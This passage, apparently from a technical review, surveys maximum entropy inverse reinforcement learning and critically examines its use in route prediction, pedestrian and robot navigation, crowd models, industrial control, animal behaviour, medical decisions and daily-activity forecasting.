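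Barnes and colleagues' main new algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, assumes that a driver chooses randomly for the first H steps, favouring better options, and then follows the best route to the destination. With H = 0 it becomes maximum margin planning, with H = 1 the Boltzmann-rational model, and with no limit on H it becomes MaxEnt IRL. Setting H to 10 gave the most accurate routes and made training 70 percent faster than with MaxEnt IRL. They suggest that people may compare all the routes over a short distance and only approximate what lies beyond it. A finite H also avoids the infinite partition functions that loops can cause.

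The final model's best route matched the driver's exactly on 49.6 percent of trips worldwide. The hand-tuned baseline, which takes the fastest route after adding penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, matched on 42.8 percent, and the fastest route alone on 38.9 percent. The gain over the hand-tuned baseline is 6.8 percentage points, or about 16 percent. Average overlap with the real route rose less, from 69.1 to 72.1 percent. Training the final model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, with the work spread over many machines.

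Learning a reward also suits a navigation service, which can calculate the reward of every road once, store the results and use a fast search to answer each request. A learned policy would have to run again at every step of every requested route.

### How much of the gain comes from maximum entropy?

Barnes and colleagues compared several methods and reward models in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Orlando. The table shows the percentage of driving routes that each combination matched exactly. The hand-tuned baseline matched 42.7 percent.

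| Reward model | Maximum margin | Boltzmann-rational | MaxEnt IRL | Receding horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 42.4% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 42.4% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Weight for each road segment | 48.5% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Network and segment weights | 46.8% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 50.3% |

With a linear reward, MaxEnt IRL scores 2.5 points higher than the hand-tuned baseline. The richest reward model adds another 4.9 points, about two thirds of the total gain. Nearly all of those 4.9 points come from the segment weights, since the neural network alone adds only 0.2 points.

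The Boltzmann-rational model does just as well with a linear reward, so even the first 2.5 points are not specific to maximum entropy. The two models are within a point of each other in every row. Both beat maximum margin planning by 0.5 to 3.8 points, so allowing for imperfect drivers seems to matter more than how a model allows for them.

MaxEnt IRL's advantage in log probability in the Pittsburgh results was also inconsistent. With a linear reward, the Boltzmann-rational model gave real driving routes a higher average log probability than MaxEnt IRL did (−3.9 versus −4.4). With the richest reward, MaxEnt IRL's average was slightly higher. Using segment weights without the network made MaxEnt IRL more accurate but reduced its average log probability to −26.7, so a model can pick good routes while giving very poor probabilities.

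Part of the gain from segment weights also comes from correcting map errors rather than learning drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a useful road as private because it had a gate, which was never closed. The model learned a large positive adjustment for that segment, which cancelled the error. This improves directions in Nottingham but reveals little about what drivers like, and the model cannot learn such an adjustment for a road with no recorded trips.

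The receding horizon method beat the next-best method by only 0.23 points for driving (p = 0.051) and 0.18 points for mopeds and other two-wheelers (p = 0.122). Neither gain meets the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, though Barnes and colleagues call both significant.

They acknowledge that, because of bad demonstrations, some of the rewards the model learned will not reflect people's true preferences. Separate regional models cannot share what they learn, and the travel times came from historical traffic instead of live conditions. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, add that a platform selected the observed routes, so when someone follows the app's directions, their route reflects how the app chooses routes as well as their own preferences.

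### The same model in transport research

Recursive logit, the transport researchers' version of the model, applies Rust's hidden shocks to a road network. Fosgerau and colleagues introduced it in 2013. The traveller chooses one road at a time, with probability

P(a | s) = exp(r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)),

where s′ is the next road and V is the soft value. Multiplying these probabilities along a route gives

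P(route) = exp(total reward − V(start)).

The soft value of each road in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and V is zero at the destination. Since V(start) is log Z, the result is exactly the MaxEnt IRL formula. Tran and colleagues list the conditions: the outcome of each action must be certain, later rewards must not be discounted, and the traveller must be sure to reach the destination eventually.

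Economists often use the fitted weights to calculate the value of time, which planners use to judge whether a faster road is worth building. If a minute of travel has a weight of −0.2 and a dollar of toll has a weight of −0.5, the driver would pay 40 cents to save a minute, or $24 to save an hour. The temperature cancels in the ratio of the two weights.

But the ratio is right only if the features separate tolls from other qualities of the road. If toll roads are also smoother and the analyst has no data on smoothness, drivers will seem to mind tolls less than they do. The estimated value of time will then be too high, even if the model fits the routes well.

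### Different rewards for different trips

Both methods usually give a road the same reward whatever the destination. In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, Zhao and Liang (2022) adapted adversarial IRL so that the reward could depend on the trip. They tested it on 24,470 taxi trips in a part of Shanghai with 712 road links. They left out trips of fewer than 15 links because about 80 percent of those followed the shortest path and the models hardly differed on them.

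Their model performed best on every measure, including for destinations absent from the training data. It and two other neural-network methods clearly outperformed recursive logit and path size logit. Path size logit is a standard model that chooses from a short list of routes and corrects for overlap between them. Recursive logit was slightly worse than path size logit at reproducing routes, especially with little training data.

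The result is stronger evidence for richer rewards than for adversarial training. The network's inputs included the length of the shortest path to the destination and the number of turns along it. Zhao and Liang found that without such information, adversarial IRL could get stuck in loops and never reach the destination. These inputs give the network part of the solution to the planning problem, and they make the reward harder to interpret as a fixed preference for certain roads.

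Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, let the cost of every road vary from trip to trip. They used data from 131,792 trips in Seoul. A neural network estimates each road's perceived cost to the driver from the traffic, the trip's start and end, and how sharply the driver accelerated and turned on earlier days. The predicted route is the one with the lowest total cost.

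Kim and colleagues report that their method reproduced routes better than five earlier models, including recursive logit and adversarial IRL. The comparison favoured those two because it scored them on the closest of 30 sampled routes. However, the new method doesn't provide route probabilities. Many sets of costs also lead to the same lowest-cost route, so Kim and colleagues penalise costs that differ greatly from observed travel times. The costs they recover therefore partly reflect that penalty.

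### Do taxi drivers' preferences change?

Researchers can also use IRL to compare the same drivers at different times. In *DHPA*, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied how taxi drivers in Shenzhen look for passengers, using data from 17,877 taxis. They used relative entropy IRL, the sampling method of Boularias and colleagues, to fit separate weights for each driver in each month. Four features concerned the driver's circumstances, such as the distance from home, and six concerned habits, such as seeking areas with many pickups or light traffic.

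The researchers selected three groups of 200 drivers from the city's highest earners: those whose hourly earnings rose most between July and December 2016, those whose earnings barely changed and those whose earnings fell most. In the first group, the weights on pickups and traffic changed significantly after four or five months. About 62 percent of these drivers put less weight on areas with many pickups, perhaps because those areas are crowded. The drivers with steady earnings showed no significant changes, while those with falling earnings changed many weights in no consistent direction.

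This is suggestive, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it appears. Pan and colleagues ran 50 separate tests on the improving drivers, then corrected for multiple testing only among six tests on the three features that had looked promising. The change in the weight on trip time was not statistically significant even after that correction. *Dissecting the Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2019) had reported all three changes without a correction.

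The weights may also have changed because the drivers learned more about the city. A driver who discovers where passengers wait will behave differently even if their preferences stay the same, and the method cannot distinguish this from a change in preferences. It also assumes nearly optimal behaviour, which may not hold for people who are still learning.

### Tolls, closures and whole days

Recent work extends the approach from single trips to whole days, in which people also choose where to go, when to leave and how long to stay. Tran and colleagues describe studies that learned rewards for daily schedules from mobile-phone records and from a travel survey in Singapore. These models can generate plausible schedules, but the state has to record the time and any remaining commitments. Otherwise, a parent who stays at home to look after a child may seem to prefer staying at home.

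Tran and colleagues find much less evidence on how well learned rewards predict responses to real changes, such as a new toll, or how well they transfer to another city's roads. Zhao and Liang removed a road from their map to show how the predicted routes would change, but the closure was hypothetical, so there was no real behaviour to compare with the predictions. A driver who avoids a new toll may dislike paying, or may be avoiding traffic caused by other drivers' detours. If thousands of drivers respond at once, they change the travel times they based their decisions on, so predicting the effect of a toll also requires a model of congestion.

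## How is it used for pedestrians, cars and robots?

A driver on a road network has only a few choices at each junction, but someone crossing a car park can walk in any direction, and a robot trying to get past must predict that person's path almost immediately. Researchers have applied MaxEnt IRL to such problems since 2009, and more recently to industrial equipment and very large populations.

### Predicting where someone will walk

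In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) learned from observed behaviour how strongly people avoid different features of their surroundings. Because the model learns about features rather than particular places, it can still predict paths after someone rearranges a room, or in a different building. A robot can then weigh its own travel time against the disruption it would cause. Suppose a walker has a 60 percent chance of using a doorway in the next few seconds, and the robot's designers treat getting in someone's way as equal to ten seconds of delay. The robot should then accept a detour of up to six seconds to avoid the doorway. The 2019 survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* describes this work as influential.

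Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012), in *Activity Forecasting*, applied the same approach to 92 videos of people walking up to a car, leaving one or passing through the scene. The states are small patches of ground, and an action is a step in some direction. Software estimated the probability that each patch contained each of nine categories, such as grass, pavement, building and car. For each category, the features were that probability and three measures of how near the category was. A constant feature for travel time and three features from a person-tracking program made 40 in total.

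The tracking program makes mistakes, so the model learns a weight, θ₀, for its output. For each step, the model adds θ₀ log p(u | s) to the exponent, where u is the tracked position and s is the true one. Suppose the tracked position is 7.4 times as probable if the walker is on the kerb as if the walker is on the road. This multiplies the odds of the kerb by 7.4 if θ₀ = 1, but by only 2.7 if θ₀ = 0.5.

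Kitani and colleagues first tested forecasts with the start and destination given and the tracking features switched off. They compared their model with two others. One chose each step from the features of the neighbouring patches, and the other used counts of how people had moved from each patch before. They scored each model on the probability it gave the real path and on the distance between that path and 5,000 paths sampled from the model. Their model did best. It had learned, for example, that people often keep to the pavement even when cutting across the car park is shorter. However, the other two models did not plan ahead, so they could not use the destination.

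When the destination is unknown, the model infers it from the same ratio of partition functions as for taxi trips. Almost any point on the edge of the scene could be the destination, and a separate backward pass for each would be slow. If every action has only one possible outcome, the start and destination can swap roles, so one pass from the start covers every destination.

### Robots that share a corridor with people

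Kitani and colleagues modelled how fixed surroundings affect pedestrians, but not how other moving people affect them. A robot in a corridor also has to account for the person coming towards it, who is reacting to the robot.

Suppose a robot and a walker meet head-on, and each can keep right or left. Their joint reward is 0 if both keep right and pass comfortably, −1 if both keep left and pass awkwardly, and −5 if they choose differently and collide. Applying the exponential formula to the pair gives a 72 percent chance that both keep right, 27 percent that both keep left and 1 percent that they collide. Predicting each of them separately, with the same overall preference for the right, would give a 40 percent chance of collision.

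*Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, 2016) presents a joint model of this kind, in which each trajectory describes the movements of everyone in the encounter, including the robot. The features include travel time, speed, acceleration and distance to obstacles. The model first assigns a probability to each combination of choices about whether people pass one another and the obstacles on the left or right, then to the exact paths within that combination.

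Training used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses the slope of the probability to find likely paths, to estimate the model's average features. This method is too slow for a moving robot, so the robot instead computes the most likely path for each combination of sides and follows the one from the most likely combination. It can replan five times a second.

The researchers tested the model's predictions on two sets of recorded walks. In one, four people in a motion-capture area memorised newspaper articles at numbered places and walked to the next place at a signal, so they often had to dodge one another. The other covers 12 minutes at a hotel entrance. Given each person's final position, the model predicted paths up to four seconds ahead more accurately than three alternatives: an earlier version of the method, a collision-avoidance rule called reciprocal velocity obstacles,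 and the social forces model, which treats goals as forces that pull people and obstacles as forces that push them away.

In a further test, ten people each watched 40 animations and judged whether the paths came from humans or a machine. They judged 79 percent of the recorded walks to be human, compared with 68 percent of the new model's paths, 40 percent of the earlier version's and 35 percent of the social forces model's. The new model's lead over the other two was statistically significant, though the panel was small.

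The live tests used a robotic wheelchair with laser sensors. In one run, a pedestrian insisted on passing an obstacle on the side the wheelchair had planned to use, and the wheelchair changed its prediction and gave way. In another, two people walking side by side blocked a hallway. The model predicted that they would make room, so the wheelchair began to move aside before they did. In a third, the user could influence the choice of path with a joystick, whose input added a penalty to paths that led away from the chosen direction. These runs show that the system works on a real machine, but they were individual encounters with no comparison to another method, and the researchers assumed that the pedestrians' destinations were known.

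The researchers made the comparison with an ordinary planner, A*, in simulation. They recorded two people avoiding a third in a hallway, replaced the third with a simulated robot and replayed the other two people's movements. A* searches for the best route, and here it assumed that people keep walking at a constant velocity. The results are averages over ten scenarios.

| Planner | Closest distance to a person | Average speed | Time steps blocked |
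|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 0.34 m | 0.56 m/s | 0% |
| A*, planned gap of 0.2 m | 0.16 m | 0.49 m/s | 1% |
| A*, planned gap of 0.8 m | 0.38 m | 0.27 m/s | 60% |

With A*, the robot either came too close to people or stood still most of the time, which is known as the freezing robot problem. But the test favoured the learned model, because the recorded people had already made room for someone, as that model predicts people will. They also could not react if the robot moved differently from the person it replaced.

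### When people want different things

One shared reward makes sense in a corridor, where everyone wants to avoid a collision. Kretzschmar and colleagues point out that it would not suit an evacuation, where people look after themselves.

In their 2010 paper on causal entropy, Ziebart and colleagues fit a separate reward for each player in a simulated chase. Three players move on a 4-by-4 grid, and each likes or dislikes sharing a square with each of the others. Their moves succeed between 20 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the player. An evader may help its pursuer corner a second evader that the pursuer prefers, and so be left alone. In each of six settings, the researchers trained on five games of 40 steps and tested on one more. The causal model consistently outperformed the older formula, but the test was small and artificial.

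Fitting several rewards at once also makes the problem non-convex, because how often two players meet depends on the product of their probabilities of going to the same square. Occupancy measures removed such products for a single driver, but they do not help with players who choose independently. Suppose two friends either both go to a café every day or both stay at home every day. Averaging these two patterns puts both at the café on half the days and both at home on the rest, which they cannot do without coordinating.

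Assuming that all the players share one reward avoids the problem. Ziebart and colleagues instead fit one player at a time, hold the estimated policies of the others fixed, and repeat. If those estimates are wrong, the player's observed averages may be impossible to match, so the method matches the averages that the player's recorded actions would produce against the estimated policies. It does not guarantee the best solution.

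*Forecasting Interactive Dynamics of Pedestrians with Fictitious Play* (2016) applies the ordinary maximum entropy method to recorded walks to learn feature weights, then uses those weights in fictitious play to predict how pedestrians will interact. In fictitious play, a procedure from game theory, each simulated pedestrian repeatedly responds to how the others have behaved so far.

### Crowds too large to follow person by person

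Modelling every encounter is impractical in a crowd of thousands. In a mean-field game, each person responds only to how the crowd is distributed, for example the share of people in each part of a station. In equilibrium, each person's policy is the best response to that distribution, and the distribution stays the same when everyone follows the policy. An analyst who has observed the crowd can hold its distribution fixed, which reduces the problem to one person whose policy must also reproduce that distribution.

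*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* covers crowds that care about their long-run average reward, with no discounting. The usual proof that the soft Bellman equation has a unique solution needs a discount factor below 1, so it fails here. The paper restores the proof by separating out the part of each transition that is the same whatever people do. If one step in five moves a person at random, that part adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it cannot affect the choice. The remaining probability, 0.8, then acts as a discount factor.

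One of their two examples concerns computers infected with malware. Each computer has an infection level from 0 to 0.9. Its owner can repair it, which resets the level to 0, or do nothing, in which case the level stays the same or rises at random. The owner's reward falls with the computer's infection level, with that level multiplied by the population average, and with the cost of repair. In the equilibrium the researchers computed, owners repair at level 0.5 and above. The recovered policy is close to this, with its largest error at 0.5, where it repairs 86 percent of the time.

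This tests the optimisation more than the inference, because the policy can already be worked out from the known distribution of infection levels. For example, equal shares of computers are at levels 0.4 and 0.5. If any owners at 0.5 did nothing, some of their computers would stay there and make that share larger, so all those owners must repair.

The example also cannot separate two of the weights, because the average infection is fixed at 0.317 and the second feature is therefore always 0.317 times the first. An owner who minds only their own infection can behave identically to one who minds it more when infection is widespread, although the two would respond differently if the population became healthier.

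### Driving and industrial control

Much of the early work on driving styles, including Levine and Koltun's, used simulators. Wulfmeier and colleagues later learned cost maps from large driving datasets. A cost map assigns each patch of ground a number for how undesirable it is to cross, and a planner finds the path with the lowest total. Engineers can keep a familiar planner and replace only the numbers they used to set by hand. An earlier planner for outdoor robots, by Ratliff and colleagues, learned terrain costs in a similar way. Finn and colleagues ran their robot arm tests, which involved plates and almonds, on real hardware.

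Factories already have years of records of what their controllers did. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat such records as demonstrations in *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. But a plant may switch between recipes or target temperatures, and its records may not be labelled with the one in use. A single reward fitted to all the records would be a compromise between these different goals.

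Lin and colleagues therefore add a variable z for the operating mode to adversarial IRL. A neural network estimates z from a recorded run, and the reward and policy both take z as an input. Training also encourages behaviour from which the network can estimate z, so that the reward and policy depend on z.

The tests used two simulated processes. In a bioreactor, the state is the concentrations of the raw material and the product, and the controller sets the light and the inflow. In a stirred tank, the controller adjusts a coolant valve to bring the temperature from 88°C to 90°C or 86°C. Each experiment used 2,112 unlabelled runs. The experts were controllers trained by reinforcement learning and, in a second tank experiment, a conventional feedback controller.

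The learned controllers behaved much like the experts in both modes, although a small temperature error remained in the tank. Lin and colleagues showed this with plots of typical runs and did not test another method for comparison. The tank is a weak test of whether the network can identify the mode, because the state includes both the temperature and its distance from the target, and adding the two gives the target. Training involves running unfinished policies, so a real plant would need either an accurate simulator or some tolerance for mistakes.

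### Inferring what is forbidden

Some behaviour reflects a constraint rather than a preference. Aggressive and cautious drivers weigh time and comfort differently, but both must avoid walls. Constraint inference tries to identify such forbidden states. It assigns zero probability to every trajectory that passes through one, so the partition function sums over only the permitted trajectories.

Suppose three routes have the same reward, but drivers use only two of them. With all three permitted, each has probability 1/3. Forbidding the unused route raises the other two to 1/2, which improves the log-likelihood by log 1.5, or 0.41, per trip. If the unused route had a reward three units lower, forbidding it would add only 0.02, because the model already gives that route a low probability. Forbidding an unused state can never lower the likelihood, so the analyst has to decide how large a gain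 is enough to justify the constraint.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* deals with experts who share limits but have different preferences. The algorithm sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups, with the number of groups chosen by the analyst, and fits a MaxEnt reward to each. It then forbids the unvisited state whose exclusion most improves the overall likelihood, and continues until the gain falls below a threshold.

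The researchers tested it on small simulated grids where nobody could enter the water. Half of the 20 demonstrations came from an expert who preferred grass and half from one who preferred rocks. On a 5-by-5 grid, its map of forbidden squares had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods.

Sorting the experts into groups seems to explain little of this improvement. In 50 repeated runs, the average error was 0.023 with two groups and 0.027 with one, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

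The algorithm also wrongly marked some squares as forbidden because no expert had visited them. Its threshold applies to the average gain per trip, so it is the same for two trips as for two hundred. In the three-route example, one trip on each of two routes would be enough to forbid the third. If all three routes were open and equally popular, there would be a 44 percent chance that neither of two trips used the third. The algorithm also cannot represent limits that people occasionally break, such as speed limits.

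### Have newer predictors replaced it?

Researchers now often predict pedestrians' paths without inferring a reward. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (2024) cites eleven works that forecast trajectories directly. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* reports that by 2019 a single neural network could both recognise a walker's intention and predict the path, although one such design still included an MDP-based planning stage. Gammelli and colleagues describe a similar shift across robotics, towards models that map sensor data directly to actions or to predictions of what will happen next.

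This shows which approach is popular, not which is more accurate. Kitani et al. and Kretzschmar et al. compared their methods with older models, so we can't tell from their results how MaxEnt IRL would perform against a modern neural forecaster.

Researchers have also continued to work on learned rewards. *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate* (Fahad, Chen and Guo) trained a neural-network reward on a large public dataset of pedestrians in an uncontrolled setting. More recent studies focus on learning from little data. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a few demonstrations to learn a reward map for a robot moving among people, and aims to extend the map to situations the demonstrations do not cover. The 2024 crowd study reports accurate predictions of real pedestrians from only a few training trajectories.

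A learned reward may help most when data are scarce, because a planner can use it to find a path through a scene that nobody has recorded. But predictions that are accurate for recorded crowds may still be unsafe for a robot to rely on, since people may walk differently around a robot.

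## What has it shown about animals, doctors' decisions and fraud?

In biology and medicine, the learned reward is often the finding itself, so researchers have to show that it describes what the animal or doctor was trying to achieve. In robotics, the reward only has to make the robot behave well.

Researchers most often check an inferred reward by fitting it to part of the data and measuring how much probability the model gives to the held-out rest. This can expose a bad model, but a shaped reward predicts the held-out data exactly as well as the true one. Researchers get better evidence by changing something, such as an animal's hunger or senses, and seeing whether the inferred reward changes accordingly. It can also help to compare the reward with a measurement that wasn't used in the fit, such as brain activity.

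### Worms looking for 20°C

The worm *C. elegans* seeks out the temperature at which it last had plenty of food. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how it does this. They raised worms at 20°C, put 80 to 150 at a time on plates that were warmer at one end, and tracked them for an hour. The plates covered 14–20°C, 17–23°C or 20–26°C, and on all of them the well-fed worms gathered near 20°C.

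A worm might manage this by responding only to the temperature, or also to whether the temperature is rising or falling. To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers described a worm's state by its temperature and the rate at which that temperature was changing. They left out its position on the plate, which a worm cannot sense.

Their model is a close relative of MaxEnt IRL called a linearly solvable MDP. A worm that makes no effort keeps going in roughly the same direction, and steering away from that path has a cost. The probability of the next state is

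π(s′ | s) ∝ P(s′ | s) exp v(s′),

where P describes the movement without steering and v is the value of a state. If warming and cooling are equally likely without steering, and warming has a value one unit higher, the worm warms up 73 percent of the time. Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives the same form as the 2008 formula for random environments. For a driver, that formula wrongly treats luck as a choice. It makes more sense here, because most of the randomness is in the worm's own movement, which it can steer.

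The fed worms' most desirable state was a steady 20°C, and they favoured warming below that temperature and cooling above it. They also tended to move along lines of constant temperature, as biologists already knew. Starved worms kept this habit but avoided 20°C, and they seemed to use only the temperature, not its rate of change.

Including the rate of change significantly improved predictions of held-out movements (p = 0.0002). The researchers also shuffled the temperature records 1,000 times, and neither pattern was as strong in the shuffled data (p < 0.001 for both).

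The most informative test used worms that lacked particular nerve cells. Earlier studies had found that cells called AFD neurons respond to the rate of temperature change. In worms without them, the recovered strategy no longer depended on that rate, and the worms headed for the cold. Removing another type of temperature-sensing cell, AWC, made little difference. The researchers had included the rate of change partly because of what they knew about AFD neurons, so the agreement with earlier studies is not completely independent, although the results could still have contradicted them.

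Yamaguchi and colleagues fitted a new value function for each group of worms. Their results showed that the inferred strategy changes sensibly when the animal changes, but they did not use the normal worms' reward to predict what the altered worms would do. The model describes gentle turns but misses sharp ones. The researchers suggest, but have not shown, that worms learn to head for 20°C but are born with the habit of following a constant temperature.

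### Mice in a labyrinth

A thirsty mouse's goal can change once it has drunk, whereas a worm on a plate may have the same goal for an hour. In 2021, Rosenberg and colleagues published records of two groups of ten mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes. One group was short of water and could drink from a port at the end of one passage, at most once every 90 seconds. The other group was not short of water and had no port.

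Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, extended causal MaxEnt IRL to rewards that change during a trip. The reward at time t is a mixture of a few maps:

rₜ(s) = α₁ₜ u₁(s) + α₂ₜ u₂(s) + …

Each map u gives every node a fixed reward, and its weight α changes gradually over time. Two maps and their weights require 294 numbers for a 20-second trip, whereas a separate reward for every node at every second would require 2,540.

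They used 200 trips by the thirsty mice and 207 by the others, and kept a fifth of each set for testing. For the thirsty mice, the method found one map with a high reward at the water port and another with a high reward at the entrance, which the mice treated as home. The port was more rewarding at first, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. For the other group, the method found a home map and an "explore" map, which gave a low reward at home and higher rewards through much of the maze. Both models predicted the held-out trips much better than MaxEnt IRL with a fixed reward, including the neural-network version.

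The water map is a useful check of the method because the researchers knew where the port was and that the mice were thirsty. In the group without a port, the same place had an ordinary reward. However, the groups differed in both thirst and the presence of water, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The explore map mostly shows that mice that start at home leave it.

Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering program to group trips with similar goals and timing, and this left out roughly the first 25 trips by each mouse. Selecting trips that follow the same course makes it more likely that the fitted weights will also change in an orderly way. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) raises a similar concern, that such selection would bias the data and distort the natural statistics of behaviour.

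### Do mice have three goals?

Later models replaced the gradual mixture with sudden switches. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) found two intentions in the thirsty mice and labelled them "thirsty" and "tired". The "thirsty" intention led the mice straight to the water, and the "tired" one led them back to the entrance.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) cut the thirsty mice's records into 238 stretches of 500 steps instead of selecting similar trips. They then fitted a model within the maximum entropy framework that switches between several rewards. The chance of a switch depends on where the mouse is, and the reward can depend on where it has just been. They found three modes, which they called water, home and explore.

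In the explore mode, the model inferred a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying when a mouse was already at the port. This fits the 90-second wait between drinks, which was not specified in the model. This is more interesting than finding the location of the water, although the researchers knew about the wait when they interpreted the result.

In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) used the same 238 stretches. A small neural network in their model estimates the mouse's current intention from its history. They treat the mouse as Boltzmann-rational within each intention, so this is not MaxEnt IRL proper. The average log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for the model of Ke and colleagues. If these are natural logarithms per step, the newer model typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of 52 percent,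 compared with 48 percent for Ke and colleagues' model.

That comparison may overstate how well the newer model predicts. At each step, the network's input includes the move the mouse makes at that step. Suppose the mouse always turns left under one intention and always turns right under another. If the input includes a left turn, the network can pick the first intention and appear to predict the turn perfectly. Unless the scoring removed this information, the comparison is not a fair test of prediction.

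The number of goals is also partly the analyst's decision. Ke and colleagues tried two to five modes and found that three fitted best. In the newer model, the held-out score kept improving up to six intentions, the largest number tested:

| Intentions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out log-likelihood | −0.87 | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.52 |

Sheng and colleagues chose three because the gains were getting smaller, the maze has two obvious goals, and the earlier model also had three. These are reasonable grounds for a readable summary, but they do not show that a mouse has exactly three motives.

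### Comparing the reward with dopamine

Brain activity offers evidence that does not depend on the behaviour model. In another experiment, mice wandered around an empty arena with no food or water. A depth camera recorded them, and software divided their movements into short units called syllables, such as grooming or sniffing. The researchers also recorded dopamine, a chemical messenger linked to reward, in a part of the brain called the dorsolateral striatum.

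Ke and colleagues fitted their switching model to 159 sequences of 300 syllables each, without using the dopamine data. In two of the modes, the inferred reward correlated with dopamine at 0.40 and 0.48. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which infers a range of possible rewards for each syllable instead of a single number, found that average reward correlated with average dopamine at around 0.3.

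These correlations are modest. Even a correlation of 0.48 means one quantity accounts for only about 23 percent of the variation in the other, and 0.3 means 9 percent. The figures of 0.40 and 0.48 were among the higher ones, so they may overstate the overall agreement. A simpler explanation for the correlations might be that dopamine is higher during common syllables, since IRL also tends to give high rewards to whatever an animal does often. Comparing the inferred reward with a count of each syllable would help rule this out.

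### Seabirds and other animals

Researchers have also extended Kitani and colleagues' MaxEnt method for pedestrians to birds. Tracking devices often fail to record part of an animal's journey, and Hirakawa, Yamashita and colleagues used IRL to fill in the missing parts in *Can AI predict animal movements?* (2018). According to Ke and colleagues, this work identified the environmental features that shearwaters prefer and found that males and females favoured different routes. Suzuki, Hirakawa and colleagues attached GPS loggers to black-tailed gulls and used IRL to analyse what affected their foraging routes.

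Researchers can directly check how well the model fills gaps by hiding part of a complete track and comparing it with the model's reconstruction. An accurate reconstruction would not confirm the inferred preferences, though. A bird that the wind carries along the coast may appear to prefer coasts if the analyst has no data on wind. A description of unsteered movement, like the one in the worm study, could reduce this error if it included the wind.

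Ke and colleagues also describe a study of rats moving freely in a square area. The rats' inferred rewards changed after training. As with the starved worms, the change can be linked to something the researchers did.

### Why doctors' motives are harder to check

Ashwood and colleagues mention healthcare as a field where IRL has had success. Intensive-care records seem well suited to it because they contain long sequences of measurements and decisions about ventilation, sedation and the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The inferred reward might show how doctors weigh a stable heart rate against the risks of another day on a ventilator, although the records leave out much of what doctors know.

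Suppose a group of ventilated patients all have the same good readings, but half have a weak cough, which nobody records. A weak cough makes it dangerous to remove the breathing tube. The doctors remove it from 90 percent of the patients with a strong cough and 10 percent of those with a weak one. In the records, they remove it half the time, so the exponential formula implies that they are indifferent. In fact, they strongly prefer to remove the tube when the cough is strong and to leave it in when the cough is weak, each by about 2.2 units of reward. A machine that followed the fitted policy would remove the tube from half of the patients with a weak cough, five times as many as the doctors did.

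More records of the same kind would only make the analyst more confident in this mistake. Testing the model on held-out records would not reveal the mistake either, because the model correctly predicts that doctors remove the tube half the time.

An analyst's errors about what a treatment does can also look like doctors' preferences. If the analyst overestimates how well a drug raises blood pressure, doctors whose patients still have low blood pressure will seem not to mind that it is low.

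Timing adds another problem, because staff measure some patients more often than others. Analysts usually group the data into equal periods, which can hide the order of events. If a doctor raises a dose after a bad reading and lowers it an hour later, a four-hour summary may show no change. Uneven timing may also have affected the results for the arena mice. Ke and colleagues had merged repeated syllables, so one step could last much longer than another. When they added history to the reward, held-out predictions got worse, which they attributed to the uneven steps.

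Finally, researchers cannot simply test a learned policy on patients. They can look for old cases in which doctors did what the policy recommends, but these become rarer as the number of decisions grows. If doctors agree with the policy half the time, independently at each of 20 decisions, only about one case in a million matches it throughout. Asking doctors whether the inferred weights look sensible is safer, but a reward can look sensible because it matches what they already believe.

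Organ allocation might allow a better test. Ashwood and colleagues suggest applying their method to it because the policies for allocating donated organs have changed over time. Researchers could fit the model without the dates of those changes, then check whether the inferred priorities shifted when the official ones did.

### Predicting an ordinary day

In preliminary work from 2009, Ziebart and colleagues applied maximum entropy to the daily routines of 12,248 people in the American Time Use Survey, which sorts what each person did during one day into 18 broad categories. The model accounted for age, gender and the time of day. The researchers trained it on 80 percent of the data and tested it on the rest by measuring the average number of bits needed to describe a day, with fewer bits meaning better predictions.

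| Model | Bits per day |
|---|---|
| All activities equally likely at every step | 1,200.9 |
| Markov model, based on the previous activity | 122.6 |
| Maximum entropy model | 118.3 |

The first figure corresponds to 288 independent choices among 18 activities, which suggests that the researchers divided the day into five-minute steps. Most of the improvement comes from people's tendency to continue what they were doing five minutes earlier, which the Markov model already captures.

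The maximum entropy model improved on the Markov model by 4.3 bits, which means it gave a typical person's day about 20 times as much probability. But it also used the time of day and the person's age and gender, which the Markov model did not. A Markov model with the same information might have done as well. The study tested how well the models predicted behavior and did not test whether the rewards correspond to people's motives.

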